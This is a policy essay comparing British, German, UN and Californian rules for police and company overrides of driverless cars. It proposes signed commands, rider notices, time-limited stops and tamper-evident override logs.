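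British traffic law already required a person driving a car to stop for a constable in uniform, but that rule doesn't fit a car with no driver. Part 3 of the Automated Vehicles Act adapts the existing powers to stop and direct traffic so that officers can use them on self-driving cars. It also lets officers seize and detain vehicles in some circumstances, most clearly when a car is on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator, because using such a car is a criminal offence. The Act doesn't require companies to install a remote stop button for the police.

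Ministers can require companies to collect information about their cars and share it, including with insurers. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false safety information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Whether a company must record each police order depends on the detailed regulations.

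Much of this system doesn't apply yet. In June 2025 the Department for Transport brought forward small commercial pilots of taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026, and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Waymo and Wayve, a British developer that works with Uber, announced plans for London. Companies can't yet become authorised entities or licensed operators, so the pilots depend on a separate permit scheme in the Act. A service that resembles a taxi or minicab also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A British city can therefore refuse a robotaxi service, a power that California's cities have asked for but don't have.

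### The UN regulation is not yet in force

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators in Geneva approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Headlines such as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* were accurate about the vote but could mislead readers about the law, because one of the texts, Regulation No. 185, still had to go through an objection period. It is for countries that have agreed to recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave them six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The secretary of the working party that drafted it told AFP that he expected this, and all the major car markets supported the rules.

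The other text is a Global Technical Regulation for countries that include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country is then expected to begin putting some or all of it into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. American robotaxi companies don't have to follow the regulation merely because the forum approved it.

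Both texts place most of their demands on the maker. It needs an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the driving software, according to UN News (2026). It must also present a documented argument that the car is safe and keep monitoring the car on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft Global Technical Regulation has no numerical performance limits and instead requires, for example, that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision".

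This approach is sensible for software that must handle new situations every day, because a company could train a car to pass any fixed test. But a fixed test can still settle some simple questions about obedience. An examiner can stand in a junction, raise a hand, step behind a passing bus and see whether the car still waits. Waymo's recall over hand signals suggests this test would be worth running, and a company's written argument is no substitute for it. The approval process does include trials on tracks and public roads, so an examiner may well run it.

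The British government proposed more specific guidance on police orders in April 2026. Under the version summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the driving system must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents". An agent might use lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs to tell the car to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a particular road. The software need not handle everything itself, because a maker may rely on remote staff or let the agent drive the car, as California's law does for cars with controls.

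This is proposed guidance, not the text of the regulation, and regulators aren't due to consider the official version until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Regulation No. 185 could therefore take effect about two months before they formally consider how to interpret it.

The UN rules do less for a rider who wants to stop. NHTSA's outline of the draft includes the safety of interactions between the user and the driving system, which would naturally cover a request to stop. But the driving task that the rules define excludes choosing a destination and planning a route, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. An approval authority can therefore ask whether a stop button works safely, while a national law or the operating company decides whether the rider's destination takes priority over someone else's.

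### A shuttle in a junction

A driverless shuttle could be stopped in the middle of a junction as an ambulance approaches. A police officer might wave the shuttle towards the far side while a passenger who feels sick presses the stop button and demands to get out where she is.

In Germany, the shuttle must follow the same traffic rules as a driver, and those rules put a police officer's directions above signs and traffic lights. If it recognises the officer's gesture, it should drive on. If it doesn't, or if the only way out crosses a solid line, the technical supervisor may have to approve or specify a manoeuvre. The passenger can deactivate the shuttle, but it must then go to the safest place it can reach, which is unlikely to be a junction with an ambulance approaching. The shuttle can therefore satisfy both the officer and the passenger by clearing the junction and stopping at the kerb.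 The supervisor must then contact the passenger. Sections 1d to 1l don't expressly require anyone to open the door, though keeping it shut would be hard to justify.

If the shuttle hits a cyclist, the keeper is generally liable even if not at fault. The supervisor could also be liable if she was careless, and the maker if the software was defective. The keeper's strict liability covers death, injury and damage to property, so it doesn't help a passenger who only loses twenty minutes.

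The German record should show when the passenger deactivated the shuttle, since section 1g requires the time of each deactivation. The section doesn't explicitly require the keeper to store who did it, so an investigator might have to infer this from the absence of an outside command. The officer's wave may not appear, because a gesture probably doesn't count as a command "sent" to the vehicle. If the officer had asked the supervisor to move the shuttle by radio, the record would show the supervisor's intervention, but perhaps not the officer's name or reason.

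Under the full British system, the officer could direct the shuttle much as she directs a car with a driver. The authorised self-driving entity would have to answer for a shuttle that ignored her, and the licensed operator would have to deal with one that got stuck. The regulator could fine the companies, order them to put things right or, in a serious case, suspend the authorisation. If the shuttle hit the cyclist, its insurer would normally pay first, under a 2018 Act, and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The cyclist wouldn't have to find out whether the software or the remote staff had caused the crash.

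The sick passenger is in a weaker position in Britain because the Automated Vehicles Act doesn't itself give her a right to deactivate the shuttle. She would depend on the conditions of the authorisation or permit, and on the operator's rules. In the pilots, the permit and older traffic law have to cover the officer's order too.

Regulation No. 185 would apply before the shuttle reached the junction. To get approval, the maker would have to show that the shuttle could drive safely, and under the proposed guidance the shuttle would need some way to respond when an officer told it to move. The draft regulation also has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic, which a shuttle parked in front of an ambulance would seem to cause. National law would determine who pays for the cyclist's injuries. The shuttle would have to store safety-relevant data, but an order it obeyed without incident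 might not count as safety-relevant.

### Whether one company should answer for everything

Britain goes furthest towards making companies answer for a driverless car, but critics can fairly object that this also gives companies more power over the rider. A company that is held responsible for every bad stop has a reason to limit the rider's commands. It also has a reason to do whatever the police ask, since an officer can complain to the regulator that licenses it, while an unhappy rider can do little more than stop using the service. The company also keeps most of the records that would show whether it treated the rider fairly.

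It can be worse if the company doesn't answer for the driving. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television show on her phone, but she hadn't written the software or decided that one person should monitor it for hours. The company can pay compensation, change the software and lose a licence if the law makes it responsible.

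Germany's arrangement spreads responsibility more widely, but it creates a risk for the technical supervisor, a named person who may have a few seconds to approve a manoeuvre the car suggested. If the manoeuvre goes wrong, she is easier to identify than the engineer. The compulsory insurance can pay the damages she owes, but she could still face a criminal charge.

German law also shows that the objection is only partly right. The keeper and the maker answer for the car and must make sure that it stops safely, but the rider can deactivate it whenever she likes, without having to justify her reason to them. Britain could add the same right to its authorisation requirements without making anyone less accountable.

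A right to deactivate the car doesn't help a rider who doesn't know that somebody else has given it an order. If the police ask a company to take her by a longer route and the company agrees, both may be easy to identify and sue, but neither has any reason to tell her about the request.

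## How an override can be made accountable and visible

When a robotaxi pulls over and stays there, the rider cannot tell why from the back seat. The police may have asked the company to stop it, the company may have closed the next street to its cars because of a protest, a sensor may have failed, or somebody may have broken into the company's systems.

A rider whose car stops unexpectedly ought to respond differently depending on the cause. If the police stopped it, she should probably wait for them. If the company did, she can ask for another car. After a fault it may be safest to stay inside, but if an intruder controls the car she should get out. The California DMV requires a visual indicator in the cabin that shows when the self-driving technology is engaged. That wouldn't help her much, because the software is still driving when it carries out someone else's order to stop.

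The company can't tell her who stopped the car unless it knows, so the first thing to establish is who gave the order.

### Proving authority on the street

When an officer in the road raises her hand, the car has to work out what the gesture means and whether she has the authority to make it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the car estimate its confidence in each judgment separately. The car's planning software would use both estimates to decide whether a person's directions should override the normal rules of driving, particularly at emergency scenes.

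For example, the car might estimate a 97 per cent chance that a gesture means stop and an 80 per cent chance that the person making it is an officer. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of a genuine order to stop is about 78 per cent. That is probably enough on a quiet street, where briefly obeying an impostor usually does little harm. It may be too low if the person is waving the car through a red light. *When Stopping Fails* surveys incidents and research, so it doesn't test the proposal.

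Software already reads gestures fairly well in good conditions. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that correctly interpreted traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a small, standard set of gestures, and it isn't clear how well such systems work in smoke or bad weather, or when the view is blocked.

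*RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) reports a more realistic test. The software processed continuous video of Chinese traffic police and had to identify eight gestures, or the absence of one, using only the frames it had already received. It was right 93.3 per cent of the time, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 56.6 per cent. Training added an extra penalty for mistaking "stop" for an order to move. The software can also give no answer when its confidence is low, though in the main test it needed only 51 per cent confidence to issue a command.

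General-purpose models seem to do worse. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) tested vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in ordinary language, on acted and real traffic gestures without training them for the task. In this pilot work, the models weren't reliable enough for safety-critical decisions. The paper suggests that the car also listen for sirens and whistles, which could help it work out whether a gesture is meant for it.

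None of this shows that a car can tell an officer from a man in a reflective vest. Li and colleagues used videos of traffic officers, so they didn't test whether their software could reject an impostor. A car could look for supporting evidence, such as a patrol car with its lights on, or ask the company whether dispatchers have officers at that junction. A dispatcher's confirmation is harder to fake, but it may come too late if the officer has just reached an accident.

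A car that stops in the road while it checks an officer's order can cause harm. Tandon and colleagues recount that in 2026 a robotaxi reportedly stalled in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance until first responders steered it away. If a car can't verify that an officer's order is genuine, it should therefore contact a remote assistant immediately instead of waiting in the lane.

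### Proving authority from a distance

A digital signature can prove who sent a remote command more reliably than a uniform can prove who is giving an order in person. The sender's device signs the message with a secret key, and the company checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the message, even by one house number, the check fails. Including a time and a serial number in the signed message lets the company reject an old command that someone sends again, such as yesterday's street closure. The company can also limit what each key may do, so that a dispatcher could close streets in her own county but not redirect an occupied car.

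California requires much less than this. The DMV's definition of an emergency geofencing message doesn't mention a credential. Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but a forged email that persuades an employee to redirect the fleet may not count as such a command.

The company could check a message by calling the agency back on a number it already has, although section 38751 gives it only two minutes to direct its fleet. If the message closes an area, the company could reasonably obey first and check straight afterwards, because avoiding a few streets for ten minutes rarely does much harm. If the message is a request to take a rider to a different destination, the company should check first.

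Every additional authorized user is another person who might misuse the power or lose control of a credential. If each user independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one case among N users would be 1 − 0.9999^N. That is about 1 per cent for 100 users and 63 per cent for 10,000. With 300,000 users, within RAND's "hundreds of thousands", there would be about 30 cases a year. The rate is invented, but with that many users even a very low rate produces some cases.

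This is a reason to give credentials to a few dispatch centers instead of every officer, and to have a company employee check each request to stop an occupied car. The employee's check isn't a complete safeguard, because someone who broke into the company's systems might not need a police credential. A valid credential also doesn't show that the officer had a good reason for the order.

### The Right-to-Override proposal

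Rules made in advance can specify which reasons justify an override and how long it lasts. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) drafts such rules for electricity grids, heating in public buildings and traffic signals. Mushkani is concerned that automated systems built for efficiency can harm some residents, who rarely have the authority to interrupt them.

The proposal has three levels of authority:

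- A duty engineer may stop a system for up to four hours if there is an immediate safety risk.
- A municipal controller may pause it for up to 72 hours if it exceeds agreed limits on unfairness, inaccessibility or poor service.
- A standing civic board with community members may suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or systemic.

Any resident may ask for an override, but only the controller or the board can grant the two longer kinds.

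Most of the triggers are numerical. One is a disparity ratio. It takes a group's harm relative to its normal use of the service and divides it by the same figure for everyone else. If a district uses a tenth of a city's electricity but suffers a fifth of the power cuts, its figure is 2, the rest of the city's is about 0.89, and the ratio is 2.25. Mushkani's default limit is 1.2. Another trigger is a group being unable to use the service for 30 minutes in a day. Cities would set their own limits.

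An override can only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested. For traffic signals, the fallback is fixed timings with a walk phase in every cycle and priority for buses on certain routes. Before the system starts, officials and community groups work through possible failures and rehearse whom to notify. The engineers also run the system in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but no equipment carries them out. The audit worksheets record disagreements as well as agreements. After an incident, a review records what triggered the override, how long it lasted, whom it affected and whether anyone has fixed the cause. The city publishes a notice and a machine-readable log of each override, along with annual statistics.

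Mushkani tested the triggers and fallbacks in three simulations with synthetic data. In the traffic simulation, a grid of 16 junctions, the median pedestrian's wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by six seconds. In the electricity simulation, the total shortfall stayed the same, but the disparity for customers with medical or accessibility needs fell from 5.61 to 0.69. In the heating simulation, an override spared older people in a community center two uncomfortable hours and used about 1 per cent more energy.

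These results follow largely from the design of the fallbacks. If the signals include a walk phase in every cycle, pedestrians will wait less. The simulations don't show whether a civic board would decide wisely, or whether people would request overrides for tactical reasons, a risk Mushkani acknowledges. City staff and community organisations helped choose what to measure and rehearsed the procedures, but they didn't endorse the numerical limits.

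Some of this would work well for cars, particularly the expiry times and the tested fallbacks. Four hours is far too long to keep a rider in a stopped car, but an emergency stop could lapse after 15 minutes unless the official renewed it. California requires a time limit when an official closes an area, but not when an official asks a company to immobilize one car.

The fallback needs testing too, because a place that is safe for one stopped car may not be safe for ten. Tandon and colleagues include two such cases in their survey. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as their makers intended and partially blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach. A good stopping place should also let the rider step out onto a pavement instead of into traffic.

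The civic board is harder to adapt to driverless cars because Mushkani's overrides protect residents from a machine, whereas a police stop uses the machine against a resident. The board would be more useful for reviewing overrides than as another body that could order them.

### What to tell the rider

Once the company has checked who sent the order, it can tell the rider about it. The screen might read: "Police asked us to stop this car because of an emergency. The stop ends at 9:57 unless they extend it. You may get out." The car should also read this aloud in a language the rider has chosen, since some riders are blind or can't read English.

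The message should include a reference number. The rider could call the police, using a number she had looked up herself, and ask whether they had stopped the car. An intruder who controlled the screen could fake a police order, but would find it much harder to add a matching entry to the police department's records.

She also needs a way to object. A button could connect her to someone who must check whether the police have the right car and whether anyone inside is ill. If the officer has mixed up two number plates, this could end the stop in a minute. A button that released the car would defeat many lawful stops, because the people the police most wanted to question would press it.

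California already has a similar rule for ordinary stops. Officers must give the reason for a traffic stop before they question anyone about a crime or a violation, unless they reasonably believe that withholding it is necessary to protect life or property from an imminent threat. The California DMV's regulations direct officers to follow this rule when they stop a driverless car, and to state their name and department. It would be odd if these duties did not also apply when an officer arranges the stop remotely.

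Police may object that telling riders the police have stopped their car helps suspects run, hide a weapon or warn an accomplice. This objection is weak in most stops, because a suspect can guess why the car has stopped without being told. It doesn't apply when the DMV bans a fleet from the freeway or a dispatcher closes the streets around a fire, because nobody in the cars is a suspect.

The case for delaying notice is much stronger when the rider doesn't yet know that anything has changed. If a kidnapper is in the car with his victim, a message that the police are redirecting the car could get her killed. The police then have a good reason to delay the notice until officers reach the car, but not to keep the override secret afterwards. A senior official who isn't running the operation could approve the delay and set a deadline. The company would then send the full explanation at the deadline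 unless the official renewed the delay. Without a deadline, an officer with many other cases may forget to send it.

In less dangerous cases the police could withhold only the reason for the stop. From the message "Stopped at the request of police; explanation to follow", a burglar would learn very little, but an innocent rider would know that the car hasn't broken down. The company shouldn't display "technical fault" as a cover story, because riders who knew that the message was sometimes false would have less reason to believe it when the brakes had failed.

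Companies should explain their own overrides in the same way, including closures like the one Waymo made before a protest.

### A record that nobody can quietly rewrite

An explanation on a screen disappears when the ride ends, so anyone investigating the stop a month later needs a record. The body that ordered the stop shouldn't be able to alter that record.

The California DMV already requires something similar for crashes. A driverless car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep the data for three years. The rule doesn't apply when a car parks on a police order without a collision. Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act covers commands from outside the car, but it leaves the record with the keeper, the same company that may have stopped the car for its own reasons.

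The company could instead link the entries. A computer calculates a short code, called a digest, from the contents of each entry and includes it in the next one. If somebody changes an entry, its digest no longer matches the copy in the entry that follows. The company, the police and an outside reviewer could each keep the latest digest, so that if one of them rewrote the log, the others could detect it.

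This method exposes changes, but not lies or omissions. An officer can enter a false reason at the start, and an employee can leave out a stop. Omissions would be harder if the car rejected any remote stop without an entry number. The reviewer could also compare the company's count of stops with the police department's.

An entry for an invented emergency stop might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
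|---|---|
| Entry number | 004172 |
| Command | Stop and stay stopped |
| Vehicle | Car 318 |
| Received | 14 March 2027, 21:42:08 |
| Sender | Officer 7731, city police; signature valid |
| Ground | Danger to life: caller reports passenger with a gun (emergency call 88-2041) |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, to 21:57:08 |
| Company action | Remote assistant 52 sent the stop at 21:42:31 |
| Vehicle action | Stopped at the kerb, 21:43:05; doors not locked remotely |
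| First notice | "Stopped at the request of police; explanation to follow", 21:43:05 |
| Reason withheld by | Duty supervisor 0904, until 22:30:00 |
| Released | 22:04:40, by officer 7731 |
| Full notice | 22:30:00 |
| Digest of entry 004171 | 3f9a…c07e |

A reviewer could learn from this that the company took 23 seconds to pass on the command and that the car stopped 34 seconds later. The car stood at the kerb for over 21 minutes, and the stop ran seven and a half minutes past its time limit without a recorded extension. The supervisor had a reason to withhold the explanation at first, but it is less clear why the rider waited another 25 minutes for it after the police let the car go.

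The reviewer could look up the emergency call to confirm that somebody had made it, but the entry can't show whether the caller was telling the truth. It also doesn't show whether officer 7731 sent the command herself or a colleague used her device, or what happened at the roadside. The doors may have been unlocked, for example, but the passenger was hardly free to leave if two officers stood outside them. To find out what happened there, the reviewer would need the officers' body-camera video and the rider's account.

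### Whether the log would track riders

Privacy advocates could object that a record of when and where the police stopped people is itself a surveillance tool. The invented entry doesn't name the rider, but the company knows who booked car 318 that night. A police department could also treat the log as a list of people it had once suspected, and search it when investigating later crimes.

California's privacy rule requires companies to either give passengers a written description of the personal information they collect or make that information anonymous. The rule might not cover the record of an emergency stop. The California DMV's definition of personal information excludes anything necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle, and a company could argue that this includes the record.

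Without a log, riders would be just as easy to track, because the company has records of all its trips anyway, but they would lose the means to prove that the police had stopped them without a reason. It would be better to keep the log separate from the booking records and let the reviewer link the two only when a rider complains or a court orders it. The police should be able to see the entries for their own orders but not search the log by rider. The system should also record every search of the log, including the reviewer's.

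The company should eventually delete the details, perhaps after the time for a complaint or lawsuit has passed. It can do this without breaking the chain if it keeps the details in a separate file and puts only their digest in the permanent log. Once it deletes the file, the digest stays in the log but reveals very little about the rider.

### Adding up the overrides

Totals can show patterns that a single entry can't, such as the police stopping cars far more often in one part of a city, but the official totals are incomplete. The California DMV requires quarterly reports of immobilized vehicles, which it defines as cars that stop in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and need someone to retrieve or drive them. A company could stop a hundred cars at the kerb for the police, release them all, and truthfully report no immobilizations. Senate Bill 1246 will add statistics on how companies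 respond to officials, but not on the officials' reasons.

More useful totals would count each kind of override by who ordered it and on what ground. They would also show how many overrides exceeded their time limits and how often the police delayed notice. Mushkani's disparity ratio would work here too. If the police stopped 30 cars in 10,000 trips from one district and 100 in 100,000 trips from the rest of the city, the ratio would be 3. The reviewer would then know to examine the stops in that district, though the ratio wouldn't prove discrimination, since the district might have had more emergencies. Very small totals could identify a person, so the publisher might have to combine them.

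The reviewer shouldn't work for the body that gave the order. California's process for fleet restrictions doesn't meet this standard, because the DMV's own director or staff decide the case. The process is reasonably fast: a company that receives an immediate restriction has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. An outside reviewer could read every entry for an override that exceeded its time limit or involved delayed notice, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, an officer who knew which entries attracted attention could avoid review by making hers look ordinary.

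Riders need a remedy as well as a reviewer. The DMV may already demand information from a company after a credible report from the public, so a rider's complaint can start an inquiry. But that inquiry covers the company and doesn't require the police to explain themselves. A reviewer with more authority could order a refund, correct the record or suspend an officer's credential. A small fixed payment for a wrongful stop would also help, because few riders will hire a lawyer over a twenty-minute delay.

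The first row of the table below describes proposals for the police to stop cars themselves. The other rows describe current rules or, where marked, future ones.

| Arrangement | Who orders | On what ground | Who learns of it | What the record contains | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote police stop (proposed) | A police officer | Often unspecified; US law would normally require reasonable suspicion | No general duty to tell the rider | No agreed standard | A court, if the rider sues or faces charges |
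| California's emergency command | An emergency response official, through the company | An emergency for area closures; less clear for single cars | The company, with no duty to tell the rider | The company's response (under the new law), but not necessarily the official's reason | The DMV reviews the company; nobody routinely reviews the official |
| Regulator's fleet order | The DMV | Unreasonable risk, or an imminent hazard for immediate action | The company and vehicle owners; in Waymo's case the public, six days later | The order, and the company's evidence that it has fixed the problem | The DMV's director or staff, if the company asks |
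| Company command | Remote staff, or managers who change the software or service area | Safety, or the company's discretion under its terms | The rider, sometimes only after the car stops | Mostly the company's own data | The company; a regulator on safety; an arbitrator in many disputes |
| Court order | A judge, usually at the request of police or prosecutors | Depends on the order; an arrest warrant needs probable cause | The company; the rider perhaps much later | The application and the order, which the court may seal | A higher court, if someone appeals |
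| German supervisor | The technical supervisor | The car signals a need to deactivate it, or can't handle a situation alone | The people inside, immediately after a safe stop | The intervention, with its time and related vehicle data | The Federal Motor Transport Authority, on safety |
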